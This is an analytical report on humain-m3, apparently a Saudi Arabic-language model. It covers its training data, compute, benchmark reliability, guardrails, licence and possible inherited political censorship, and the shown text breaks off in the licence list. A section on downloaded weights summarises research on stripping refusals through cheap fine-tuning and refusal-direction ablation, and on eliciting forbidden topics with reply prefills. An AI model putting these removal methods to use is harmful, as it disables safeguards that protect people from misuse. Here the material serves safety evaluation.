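Boukhalfa and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether the quantity of Arabic text matters. They collected 885 billion tokens of raw Arabic web text. Basic cleaning reduced this to 325 billion, and removing dialect reduced it to 275 billion. They then used a scoring model to filter out low-quality or unsafe documents, and removed duplicates, leaving 215 billion tokens, or 24% of the original.

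They then trained Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model in Google's family, on a billion tokens from different stages of this process and averaged its scores on four Arabic tests. Before this training, the model scored 66.9. It scored 66.8 after training on raw text, 67.5 with basic cleaning and 70.3 with full filtering. On this evidence, filtering helps, but about three quarters of the advantage came from one test, AlGhafa. The other three improved by between 0.8 and 1.7 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

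Training all the parameters on 5 billion filtered tokens raised the average to 73.6. A faster method reached 73.2 in about half the time. It fully retrained only the last eight layers and the token table, and made small, compressed adjustments elsewhere. With this method, the first billion tokens added 3.4 points and the next four billion added 2.9, so the returns were already falling. Boukhalfa and colleagues didn't measure the effect on English. They also point out that they can't tell from their tests whether the gains came from new knowledge or from better use of knowledge already in Gemma.

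They continued pre-training their final model on 40 billion tokens, then trained it on a million instruction and safety examples. The second stage raised its average score on seven Arabic tests by only 0.5 points. If humain-m3 behaves similarly, its scores on such tests will mainly reflect the continued pre-training and be little help in judging how well it follows instructions or refuses harmful ones.

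Work in Qatar by Abbas and colleagues shows how much the last phase of training can matter. Their model's Arabic average was 63.3% both before and after training on 50 billion tokens of carefully selected text. A final annealing phase on 8 billion more tokens raised it to 65.1%. In another run, training on 30 billion tokens of English text and Arabic translations lowered the average to 57.3%, and annealing then raised it to 65.6%.

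Abbas and colleagues finally averaged the parameters of three checkpoints, with weights of 60%, 20% and 20%. The combined model scored 66.6%, higher than any of the individual runs. The gain was a modest 3.3 points, but the English score didn't fall.

Humain concludes that data quality matters more than quantity, since its earlier models used about a trillion tokens and scored lower. That comparison is weak because the new model is also three times the size of the better earlier model and started from a newer base. The controlled test on raw and filtered text is better evidence.

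| Model | Starting point | Text in the Arabic stage (tokens) | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | Own model, 4 trillion English tokens | 1.2 trillion | Arabic and English, shares not given |
| Falcon-H1-Arabic | Built on Falcon-H1 | About 300 billion | Nearly equal parts Arabic, English and multilingual |
| Fanar-27B | Gemma 3 27B | About 166 billion | Mostly 45% Arabic, 45% English, 10% code |
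| AQL-Lite 12B | Gemma 3 12B | 40 billion | Standard Arabic only |
| humain-m3 | MiniMax-M3 family | Over 1 trillion Arabic | Not disclosed |

humain-m3 stands out for the amount of Arabic, which is hard to reconcile with strict filtering. If developers kept only 24% of raw web text, as Boukhalfa and colleagues did, they would need about 4 trillion raw tokens to end up with one trillion. MiniMax may have filtered less strictly, repeated some of the text, or used sources outside the open web. A much larger model can also absorb more text than a 12-billion-parameter one, so falling returns in a small experiment don't show that the extra tokens were wasted.

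### How much computing did it take?

Humain has given no figure, but a standard formula allows an estimate. Besides the two operations per active parameter for processing a token, training needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a trillion tokens, the total is

6 × 23 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ operations

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used in training. Training runs use only part of this capacity, about 42% in the case of ALLaM 7B, according to HUMAIN. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the Arabic training would take about 96,000 chip-hours, or four days on 1,000 chips.

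This estimate is closer to a minimum than to a likely total. It leaves out any English or code in the training data, which could double the estimate, and the computation for comparing tokens in attention. It also omits trial runs, hardware failures, data filtering, testing and all post-training. A mixture of experts also tends to use chips less efficiently, since tokens have to move between chips that hold different experts.

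By the same formula, the Qatari project, with 166 billion tokens and 27 billion parameters, would have needed about 19,000 chip-hours. Abbas and colleagues report about 75,000 on H100 chips, four times as many, for a programme of several separate runs. At the same ratio, humain-m3 would have taken about 380,000 chip-hours, or 16 days on 1,000 chips.

The number of chips also has a lower limit, because training requires storing more than the weights. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the adjustments to them, and running averages of past adjustments. All 428 billion parameters would need 6.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of at least 86 H100 chips before any text is loaded. A company that trains models of M3's size already has such a cluster, and even 16 days of training fits easily within the three months between the releases of M3 and humain-m3. Collecting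 and filtering a trillion tokens of Arabic probably took longer than training on them.

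## Is it better at Arabic than the leading general models?

In Humain's own testing, humain-m3 averaged 89.37% on seven public Arabic tests, about two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (87.34%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (87.30%). MiniMax-M3, the model it is built on, averaged 80.34%. The lead over Claude and GPT is probably too large to come from luck in the choice of questions, but different test settings or a modest number of test questions in the training text could produce it. Most of the questions resemble school exams, so a high average is weak evidence of how well the model chats, handles dialects or carries out longer tasks.

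### Humain's scores

HUMAIN reported a separate score for each of the seven tests. Two publications about public rankings of Arabic models describe all seven: Hugging Face's post *The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard 2* (2025), and *HELM Arabic* (2025) by Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, which covers Stanford University's ranking.

| Test | humain-m3 (%) | Subject | Where the questions come from |
|---|---|---|---|
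| AlGhafa | 86.45 | True and false statements, reading, sentiment | Existing public datasets, six of them in the Hugging Face ranking |
| ArabicMMLU | 90.70 | School and university subjects | 14,575 questions in 40 tasks, from exams in Arab countries |
| Arabic EXAMS | 67.67 | High school subjects | Arabic part of a multilingual collection of exam questions |
| MadinahQA | 95.44 | Arabic language and grammar | An AI university in Abu Dhabi (MBZUAI) |
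| AraTrust | 97.53 | Safety, ethics, privacy, truthfulness | 522 questions written by people |
| ALRAGE | 94.63 | Answering from supplied passages | Questions a language model wrote from 40 Arabic books, checked by native speakers |
| Translated MMLU | 93.20 | 57 academic and professional subjects | Human translation of an English test |

Six of the tests are multiple choice. In ALRAGE, the model writes an answer and another language model grades it.

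The published average is the mean of the seven scores, which add up to 625.62. Wallstreetcn reported that humain-m3 came first on five of the tests.

The clearest result is humain-m3's gain over its base, MiniMax-M3. The Arabic training cut the average share of wrong answers from 19.7% to 10.6%, removing nearly half of the errors. The two models have the same size and design, so this gain has fewer other possible explanations than a difference from Claude or GPT would. MiniMax-M3 was seven points behind Claude Opus 5, so humain-m3's whole lead over Opus 5 comes from the Arabic training.

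### How much is a two-point lead worth?

A lead of 2.03 points in an average of seven tests is a total of 14.2 points, which could be spread in many ways. For example, humain-m3 would have the published lead over Claude Opus 5 if it won by nine points on one test and by two points on each of four others, and lost by 1.4 points on each of the remaining two. Without the nine-point test, that lead would shrink to less than 0.9 points. The average therefore depends heavily on which tests are included and on the decision to weight them equally. One question in AraTrust counts about 28 times as much as one in ArabicMMLU, because AraTrust has far fewer questions.

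The weighting may also count knowledge of grammar twice. ArabicMMLU has sections on Arabic grammar and general Arabic, which are also the subjects of MadinahQA, and Mai and colleagues cite the same paper as the source of both benchmarks. A model with extra training on Arabic text would probably do well on both.

Small tests are also less precise. The questions in a test are a sample of all those its makers could have chosen, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a share p of correct answers on n questions, the typical size of this variation is

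standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

humain-m3 scored 97.53% on AraTrust's 522 questions, which gives a standard error of 0.68 points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 1.3 points either way. One point on AraTrust is about five questions, so a model that trailed humain-m3 by one point might be just as good. On ArabicMMLU, the margin is about half a point.

The average is more precise than the score on a single small test because random errors partly cancel out. Translated MMLU has about 14,000 questions. If AlGhafa, Arabic EXAMS, MadinahQA and ALRAGE had just 500 each, which is a cautious guess, the margin of error on humain-m3's average would be about 0.85 points. The margin of error on the gap between two similar models would be about 1.2 points, though probably smaller in practice because all the models answered the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong.

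The lead over Claude Opus 5 exceeds that margin, so sampling luck probably doesn't explain it. The 0.04-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too small to rank them. But the formula covers only error from the selection of questions. Error from faulty prompts or scoring doesn't shrink as the number of questions grows.

### Did Humain test the models in the same way?

Humain uses the same seven tests as HELM Arabic, so it may have borrowed the method too. Mai and colleagues give each model the question without any worked examples (zero-shot prompting) and label the answer options with Arabic letters. They use at most 1,000 randomly chosen questions from each subset of a test, turn off thinking, and exclude models that can't run without it.

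Wallstreetcn reported Humain's averages without any such details. One score, 97.53%, doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 522, since 509 gives 97.51% and 510 gives 97.70%. Humain may have averaged the scores for separate topics, averaged several runs or used a slightly different set of questions.

Turning thinking on could easily change a model's score by two points. If humain-m3 used thinking and the other models didn't, the comparison would be unfair. If thinking was off for every model, the comparison would be fair, but it would not show what Claude and GPT can do at their best. Someone choosing a model for difficult legal or scientific questions in Arabic would probably leave thinking on.

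Two rankings show how much a score can depend on the method. In HELM Arabic, the best open-weight model was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, with an average of 78.6%. The same version scored 37.2% on ArabicMMLU in QIMMA, a ranking from the Technology Innovation Institute, according to AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues in *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). If it had also scored 37.2% on ArabicMMLU in HELM Arabic, it would have needed to average 85.5% on the other six tests to reach the same average.

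A difference in method is the more likely explanation. QIMMA's software compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options, which can penalise a model trained to reply in another form. AlQadi and colleagues also used a Qwen3 235B model to check the quality of their Arabic questions, which would be a strange choice if it could answer only about a third of them. The way a test is scored can evidently change a model's result by much more than the two points separating humain-m3 from Claude.

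Bugs have also affected these tests. The first version of HELM Arabic left out the accompanying text for some questions in ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA, so models had to answer without it. Mai and colleagues announced a correction on 3 June 2026, which changed some scores slightly. Humain published its results three months later, so they should be free of this error if Humain used the corrected software. The first Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard had a different bug in AlGhafa. Its software checked the text of the answer options instead of their positions, which changed some small models' scores by up to 20 points but hardly affected strong models.

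ALRAGE has another source of error, the grader. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the model Qwen2.5-72B compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it a mark from 0 to 10. If Humain used the same method, 94.63% means an average mark of about 9.5, not the share of answers that were correct. A grader may give higher marks to answers that are long or worded like the reference, which would shift some models' scores more than others'. Hugging Face doesn't report how closely the grader's marks match those of Arabic-speaking readers.

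### Errors in the questions

For QIMMA, AlQadi and colleagues checked more than 52,000 questions from 14 Arabic tests before ranking any models. Two language models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, marked each question on ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the text was readable, the question was clear and the official answer was correct. According to Hugging Face's *QIMMA قِمّة*, the team dropped a question if both models gave it fewer than seven marks out of ten. If only one did, native Arabic speakers decided whether to keep it.

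The team discarded 588 questions, about 1.1% of the total outside the programming tests. Almost three quarters of them came from ArabicMMLU, which lost 436 of 14,163 questions, or 3.1%. AraTrust lost none. QIMMA includes only these two of Humain's seven tests.

AlQadi and colleagues found several kinds of error:

- official answers that were wrong, or that pointed to an option that didn't exist
- ArabicMMLU questions with no correct option at all
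- text that a computer fault had turned into repeated or meaningless characters
- questions about a table or other material that was missing
- duplicates, especially in a test of Moroccan law
- stereotypes about whole nations or sexes, presented as correct answers in a test of Arab culture

The errors in ArabicMMLU were concentrated in some subjects, where the team discarded more than 80% of the questions, probably because the source material had been badly processed. The team discarded 436 questions in total, so each of these subjects had at most about 545.

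The real error rate may be higher, because a question with a wrong official answer could pass the check. An otherwise clear and well-written question might lose marks only for its answer and for factual accuracy, and so score eight out of ten. Two language models can also make the same mistake and both accept a wrong answer.

The flawed questions probably don't explain humain-m3's lead, because they affect every model. They might account for about a third of the 9.3% of ArabicMMLU questions that humain-m3 got wrong. But even if Claude Opus 5 lost three more points to them than humain-m3 did, the gap between their averages would change by only 0.4 points, because ArabicMMLU is one of seven tests.

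Arabic EXAMS is worth checking in the same way. humain-m3 scored 67.67% on it and 90.70% on ArabicMMLU, though both include high school exam questions. The questions in Arabic EXAMS may be harder, but the 23-point gap could also mean that many of them are faulty. A competitor also has the most room to beat humain-m3 on this test.

Translated MMLU uses human translators, which avoids the worst mistakes of machine translation, but it keeps the English test's subjects, including US history and law. A high score requires good Arabic and broad knowledge, but not much knowledge of the Arab world.

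### Could humain-m3 have seen the questions before?

All seven tests are public, so a model's training data may include their questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. ArabicMMLU came out in 2024 and EXAMS in 2020. Once a test is online, people copy it into code repositories, papers and chatbot training datasets. The school exams behind it may already have been on the web with answer keys. A program collecting Arabic text can pick up any of these copies, and training on one makes a model more likely to answer correctly, whether or not it could have worked out the answer.

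Nobody would notice copies of test questions by chance in a trillion tokens of training text. At 100 tokens per question, all of ArabicMMLU is about 1.5 million tokens, or 0.00015% of the total. Developers therefore search the training text for long strings of words that also appear in the tests, and remove the matches. This works for exact copies but misses paraphrases and translations. Exact matching is even harder in Arabic because the same word may appear with or without its short vowels, and writers often leave out the small hamza sign on the letter alif. Unless the software removes these differences first, it will treat two copies of a question as different texts.

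Moderate contamination would be enough to produce Humain's result. Suppose humain-m3 was no better than Claude Opus 5 and would have scored 87.34% on questions neither model had seen. Memorising the answers to a random 16% of the questions would raise its score to 89.37%. Claude and GPT were probably trained on some of the questions too, which makes humain-m3's advantage from contamination smaller. But humain-m3 was trained on an extra trillion tokens of Arabic, which could have included more Arabic test questions.

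There is no direct evidence that this happened, and the score on Arabic EXAMS is some evidence against it. EXAMS has been public for years, so a model that had memorised Arabic tests wholesale should have done better than 67.67%. But outsiders can't search the training text for the questions, because Humain hasn't published it.

Private tests are a better safeguard against contamination, and Arabic has several. The Saudi Data and AI Authority launched Balsam with the King Salman Global Academy for Arabic Language in 2024. It covers 67 tasks, including grammar correction and paraphrasing, and AlQadi and colleagues note that its test questions are private. AraGen, from the Abu Dhabi company Inception and MBZUAI, also uses private questions and replaces them periodically. The American company Scale ranks models by which answers people prefer on a private set of 1,000 Arabic prompts. If humain-m3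 kept its lead on tests like these, contamination would be a much less plausible explanation for that lead.

Another approach is to collect fewer questions and check them more carefully. Hugging Face's *ABBL* uses 470 questions that cover 22 skills, sampled from 64 existing Arabic datasets and checked by people. But a model that scores about 90% on 470 questions has a margin of error of 2.7 points either way, which is too wide to confirm a two-point lead.

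### What the seven tests leave out

None of Humain's tests involves a conversation. ArabicMMLU is entirely in Modern Standard Arabic, according to *ArabicMMLU* (2024), the paper that introduced it. The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard includes a dialect reading test from the Belebele collection, but Humain doesn't list it separately. AlGhafa may include some dialect questions, depending on which version Humain used. Even so, answering multiple-choice questions about a passage in Egyptian Arabic is much easier than holding a natural conversation in it.

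The high AraTrust score is weak evidence that the model is safe. Humain reported 97.53% on AraTrust while its safety training was still unfinished, so either the remaining work was very minor or, more likely, the test measures something else. AraTrust tests whether a model can pick the acceptable answer from a list. A safety test would also have to show what the model writes when someone asks for something harmful, perhaps after several attempts or under a pretext. AraTrust is also too easy to separate good models, since most of the models AlQadi and colleagues listed scored above 80%.

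Exam questions may not measure the knowledge that matters at work either. *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2026) tested models on writing company news, answering finance questions and explaining United Arab Emirates law. The best score on legal questions was 99% with the relevant statute in the prompt and 49.5% without it. Many models also added unsupported facts to their news articles. Humain could run these tests on humain-m3. The legal ones would be especially informative because they would show whether a trillion tokens of Arabic included much law, though testing knowledge of Saudi law would require separate questions.

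The suite also has no programming, web searches or other tool use, so it doesn't measure whether the Arabic training weakened MiniMax-M3's abilities in those areas. In QIMMA, the Arabic-focused model Jais 2 70B led on ArabicMMLU but solved only 19.5% of the problems in one programming test, compared with 67.7% for the best general model. A high average on Arabic tests therefore doesn't rule out a weakness in programming, though this result doesn't show that Arabic training caused the weakness, since the models didn't start from the same base.

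Tasks that require searching in a local language may be hard even for the best general models. Wallstreetcn cites a Korean study with 400 tasks that required models to search Korean websites repeatedly and check evidence. On the human-verified tasks, leading models scored between 30% and 45.67%. Humain aims to build agents for Saudi users, so a similar Arabic test would be more relevant than another set of exam questions. Following detailed instructions is a separate skill, and Hugging Face's *Arabic Leaderboards* describes a ranking just for that.

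*UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, a study of Humain's earlier model, gives an idea of what a wider test might include. It used 115 answers from Humain Chat, collected by entering 23 prompts five times each. The prompts covered standard Arabic and five regional dialects, and some were meant to draw unsafe answers. Three language models graded the answers, and ALLaM 34B averaged 4.54 out of 5 on the safety prompts.

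Testing the finished service is useful because it includes any filters and hidden instructions that Humain adds to the model. Repeating the prompts also shows whether the answers are consistent. But the 115 answers are not independent, because they come from only 23 prompts, and if one prompt is unusually easy for the model, all five answers to it will be good. With so few prompts for each dialect or type of risk, the study can reveal serious problems but can't rank two strong models. The graders are also language models, and may miss unnatural dialect that a speaker would notice at once. A useful study of humain-m3 would need several hundred prompts, native speakers from different countries, and answers from Claude and GPT mixed in without labels.

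### Current rankings and newer rivals

No independent test of humain-m3 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Dou reported the average of 89.37%, but attributed it to Humain.

Practical obstacles could keep humain-m3 off some of the obvious independent leaderboards. The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard takes models that its operators can download and run. When a reader asked why ALLaM was missing in 2025, the reply was that no version had been available for download. The same would apply to humain-m3 while its weights were unpublished. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, HELM's software went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. That was three months before humain-m3 appeared. Anyone can still run the software, but Stanford may not add many new models to the ranking.

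The results below are from QIMMA in April 2026. The average covers 14 tests, including law, medicine, poetry and programming.

| Model | Average | ArabicMMLU | AraTrust | Arab culture (ArabCulture) | Programming (HumanEval+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 68.06 | 77.54 | 90.04 | 61.75 | 67.68 |
| Karnak | 66.20 | 80.94 | 89.08 | 53.49 | 33.54 |
| Jais 2 70B | 65.81 | 81.29 | 90.23 | 83.24 | 19.51 |
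| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.75 | 73.78 | 88.51 | 63.83 | 37.20 |
| AIC-1 | 65.37 | 72.02 | 90.61 | 77.52 | 28.05 |

Humain's figures are higher than any of these, by about 9 points on ArabicMMLU and 7 on AraTrust. They don't show that humain-m3 would lead QIMMA, though, because the two methods can give the same model such different scores. The ranking also depends heavily on the subject. Qwen3.5 397B comes first overall because it is strong at programming, but it is more than 20 points behind Jais 2 on Arab culture.

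Earlier evidence on whether specialised Arabic models beat general ones is mixed. Hugging Face's post on QIMMA reports that specialised models often beat general models of the same size. Mai and colleagues found the opposite for open-weight models in HELM Arabic, but noted that the Arabic models they tested were old, with the newest family dating from October 2024. Humain's result fits both findings, because humain-m3 combines specialised training with a recent and very large base, which the older Arabic models lacked.

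Arabic.AI's closed-weight LLM-X, another specialised model, outscored general models before humain-m3 did. It had the highest average in HELM Arabic and led on six of the seven tests that Humain later used. Arabic.AI helped produce that ranking, so this result also needs outside confirmation. LLM-X is an obvious competitor, but it isn't among the models whose averages Wallstreetcn reported. In GDN Online's text of the release, Humain limits its claim to "the frontier models tested", which covers LLM-X only if Humain tested it.

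The reported averages also omit Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released in June 2026 and which was available worldwide again in July after a US export order had interrupted access. Since September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models, and MiniMax has released M4. Most of Humain's tests leave little room for improvement, so a newer model could close a two-point gap without any special training in Arabic.

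## Who can use it, on what terms and with what safeguards?

humain-m3 is available only through Humain Node, in two preview tiers. Humain opened the preview before safety training was complete and planned to publish the weights in October 2026. A search on 6 December 2026 found no report that it had done so. If the weights do come out under the licence Humain named, anyone could use them free of charge for non-commercial purposes, but Humain's filters would not come with them.

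### The two preview tiers

The limited tier applies what Humain calls a "Saudi alignment guardrail" to the model. A guardrail is a filter or rule that blocks or alters some of a model's inputs or outputs. In this tier, thinking is off, replies take longer, and answers aren't streamed (shown word by word as the model writes them). The research tier offers the full checkpoint, apparently without the guardrail, but the model still runs on Humain's machines and can't be downloaded.

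A third-party catalogue entry, LLM Reference's *HUMAIN M3* (2026), listed no price for the preview in early September. It also listed image and video input, tool use and adjustable reasoning among the model's features. The base model has all of these, so LLM Reference may have carried them over.

Humain doesn't appear to have published what the guardrail blocks, and it doesn't mention a guardrail in the text of its announcement that GDN Online carried. Judging by the restrictions on the limited tier, the guardrail probably includes a filter that checks finished answers, perhaps a second language model. Such a filter has to wait for the last token, which rules out streaming. At 50 tokens per second, for example, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to write, and the user would see nothing until the model had finished and the filter had checked the result. Thinking would add more text to check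 and lengthen the wait. If the guardrail consisted only of hidden instructions at the start of each conversation, it would cause little delay and wouldn't prevent streaming.

The limited tier is the better guide to what the public might eventually get from a Humain product. Outsiders can use it to find out which Saudi political or religious subjects the guardrail blocks, and how often it blocks harmless questions, such as a student's question about the history of a banned movement. It is poorly suited to testing difficult reasoning because thinking is turned off. The research tier is better for that, and for testing the model on dialect and exam questions and measuring its own tendency to refuse.

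Comparing the tiers is more informative than testing either alone. A researcher could send the same prompts to both several times, with thinking turned off in the research tier to match the other.

| Limited tier | Research tier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Answers | The guardrail blocks the subject |
| Refuses | Refuses | The weights produce the refusal, or a filter covers the whole platform |
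| Answers | Refuses | Chance, or hidden instructions that differ between the tiers |
| Answers | Answers | Nothing blocks the subject, though the answer may still be slanted |

MiniMax-M3 is a useful third comparison because its weights are public. If MiniMax-M3 refuses the same question in Arabic, humain-m3 probably inherited the refusal. If it answers, the Arabic training or later safety work is a more likely cause. Neither tier lets outsiders measure how easily someone could retrain the model to drop its refusals. Results from the preview may soon be out of date, since the remaining safety training is supposed to change the weights.

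### Have the weights come out?

Humain planned to finish "safety training and alignment" before releasing the weights, and to collect feedback from preview users in the meantime.

That order is defensible. Humain can quickly close a preview, block an abusive customer or add a filter, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Opening the unfinished model to researchers first gives them a chance to find faults while Humain can still fix them. The preview also adds limited risk, because anyone looking for a capable model with few restrictions could already download MiniMax-M3 and run it privately. The added risk comes from humain-m3's better Arabic, which could help someone write convincing scams or extremist propaganda. Humain has not said how it screens applicants for the research tier, so it is hard to judge how well it controls that risk.

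LLM Reference listed the weights as unreleased on 7 September. No report of a release had appeared by 6 December, five weeks after the end of the target month. Humain seems unlikely to have uploaded the files without an announcement, since it launched the model at the country's main technology conference.

The weights may be delayed because safety training took longer than planned, testers found serious problems, or Humain changed its mind about an open release. According to a November article, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* (Alhamawi, 2026), Humain's chief executive announced a December rollout of an "AI stack", a set of products that work together. Humain may be holding the weights for that launch, although the headline doesn't mention humain-m3.

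### What happens to the safeguards after a download

A guardrail is separate software. It usually works in four steps:

1. A filter checks the user's message and may reject it.
2. The platform adds hidden instructions about how to behave.
3. The model writes an answer.
4. A second filter checks the answer, then passes it on, changes it or replaces it with a refusal.

Not every guardrail has all four, and Humain hasn't said which of them its own uses. Humain's guardrail stays on its servers, so someone who downloads the weights gets only the model in step 3. NVIDIA states on its page for the base model that users are responsible for adding guardrails before they deploy it.

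Safety training instead changes the model's parameters. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or reward it for safe answers, until refusing becomes the most probable response to such requests. Every copy of the model then includes this behaviour, but anyone who has a copy can use the same method to train it to comply.

Experiments on other models suggest that this takes very little effort. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then answered most kinds of harmful request. They also found that training on ordinary, harmless instructions weakened safety, though by less. This second result matters more for honest users, because a Saudi bank that trained humain-m3 on its customer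 service records could weaken the refusals by accident, and would need to test the model again afterwards.

For a model as large as humain-m3, the obstacle is hardware more than computing time. A thousand examples of 500 tokens each come to 500,000 tokens. With six operations per active parameter per token, training on them once takes

6 × 23 billion × 500,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁶ operations

An H100 chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about three minutes. In practice, one chip can't hold the model, and small training jobs use chips inefficiently. But a common shortcut leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional parameters. At eight bits per parameter, the fixed weights take 428 GB, which fits on a rented machine with eight H100s and leaves about 200 GB for everything else.

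Another method needs no training at all. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran harmful and harmless instructions through 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the internal numbers for each group of instructions and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction r that is closely associated with refusing. They then removed that direction from the model's internal numbers x:

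x′ = x − (x·r) r

The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests and kept most of their other abilities. A user can also build this change permanently into the weights. Adding the direction instead made the models refuse harmless requests. None of the 13 models was close to humain-m3's size, so the method might need adjustment, but a larger model wouldn't obviously prevent it from working.

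Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined two such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attacker's training setup could defeat them. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training text looks more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked much of this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, but they could use the information if it was in the prompt.

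Filtering the training data comes too late for most of what humain-m3 has learned, because MiniMax had already trained the base model. NVIDIA's page lists the training data as undisclosed. MiniMax could have filtered the Arabic text, but that would not remove what the base model had already learned from English or Chinese.

Safety training is still worthwhile. Most people will use the model as released, and refusals stop casual misuse because removing them takes deliberate effort. Once the weights are public, however, Humain should assume that someone will publish a version without refusals.

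### Whose norms does it follow?

At least four influences could shape the model's answers on sensitive subjects: MiniMax's original training, the Arabic text, the remaining safety training and the guardrail. Humain has published almost nothing about any of them.

HUMAIN has been more open about the people behind an earlier model, ALLaM 34B. It says on its website that more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped refine that model, and claims "deep alignment with Islamic, Middle Eastern, and cultural nuance". Users still can't tell from this what the experts wanted the model to say. The information also doesn't apply to humain-m3, whose score on the multiple-choice AraTrust test doesn't show what it was meant to say either.

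"Saudi alignment" could mean uncontroversial things, such as quoting the Quran accurately, using the right forms of address or knowing the country's commercial law, but it could also mean limiting what people can learn or say. Saudi Arabia's 2007 Anti-Cyber Crime Law allows up to five years in prison for producing online material that harms public order, religious values or public morals. A 2017 counter-terrorism law makes it a crime to portray the king or crown prince in a way that brings religion or justice into disrepute. The crown prince chairs Humain's board, so the company has strong reasons to filter criticism of the government, and it could easily do so through a guardrail with an unpublished list of subjects.

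Outsiders could check this by asking both tiers about the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, the war in Yemen, imprisoned women's rights activists and the treatment of the Shia minority. Each question should have a politically harmless counterpart, such as a question about a murder or war elsewhere, to distinguish a political filter from a general reluctance to discuss violence. Native speakers should also read the answers, because a long answer can still omit the main fact.

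### Political behaviour in Chinese models

Because of its MiniMax base, humain-m3 could also avoid questions that are politically sensitive in China, even though China's rules for generative AI don't cover a service that only people in Saudi Arabia can use. Those rules, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values", so developers have good reason to train models to refuse or deflect questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings.

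The studies that follow tested models from other developers, not humain-m3 or MiniMax-M3, so they show what to look for in humain-m3 but not whether it is present.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter and less accurate answers. Differences in the models' age and size are unlikely to explain a gap this large on political questions in particular.

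Slanted answers are harder to notice than refusals. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. Because the US competes with China in AI, the centre's choice of questions deserves scrutiny.

Political training may also affect work unrelated to politics, and a list of political questions would not reveal such a fault. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time in ordinary tests, and about 27% of the time when the prompt mentioned that the software was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't establish the cause but thought it might be an unintended side effect of training.

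Further training can remove much of the behaviour if it is designed to do so. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer politically sensitive questions. Perplexity's experts identified about 300 censored topics, and the company built a training set of some 40,000 prompts in several languages. It reported that the new model answered such questions and still reasoned about as well as the original.

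*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, a later study by Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), shows that the old behaviour can come back. The researchers wrote the opening words of a model's reply and let the model continue, which led it to reveal subjects it normally avoided. On a model with known safety training, the method found 31 of 36 forbidden topics within 1,000 prompts. A 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 seemed free of censorship at full precision, but a lower-precision copy again gave refusals in line with the Chinese government's positions.

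That finding matters for humain-m3 because its full-precision weights need so much memory that many private users would choose a lower-precision copy. A clean result for the version on Humain Node wouldn't guarantee a clean result for those copies.

Whether humain-m3 inherited any political behaviour depends partly on which MiniMax checkpoint Humain started from. Developers usually teach refusals in post-training, so a checkpoint from before that stage would have few of them, though it could still have absorbed a slant from censored Chinese text. A post-trained checkpoint would have both the refusals and the slant. The Arabic training could then weaken the refusals, but a trillion tokens of Arabic would correct a false account of Xinjiang only if the text covered the subject and disagreed with that account. Some of the text may not do so, since Saudi Arabia co-signed a letter at the United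 Nations in 2019 supporting China's policies in Xinjiang, and Saudi media have little freedom to contradict the government.

Humain also has less reason than Perplexity to remove any Chinese political bias inherited from the MiniMax base. Perplexity's customers would notice a refusal to discuss Tiananmen, and the company could advertise the fix. For Humain, a Saudi state company, answers about Saudi Arabia and Islam matter far more, and its safety team may never test Chinese subjects. If the bias exists, outside researchers are more likely to find it, and they will need to test in Arabic as well as in English and Chinese, because a model may refuse a question in one language and answer it in another.

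### What the MiniMax licence allows

Humain plans to release the weights under the MiniMax Community License. MiniMax publishes a licence of this name with M3. It is based on the permissive wording common in open-source software, but gives free permission only for non-commercial use. Anyone may then copy, change, publish and pass on the model, as long as they keep the copyright and permission notices with it.

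Commercial users must also display "Built with MiniMax M3" prominently on a website, in the product or in its documentation. If the products and services that use the model bring in $20 million a year or less, they must notify MiniMax once by email. Above that amount, they need MiniMax's written permission in advance.

The licence also prohibits certain uses, whether commercial or not:

- generating or spreading content that breaks applicable laws
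- supporting any military purpose
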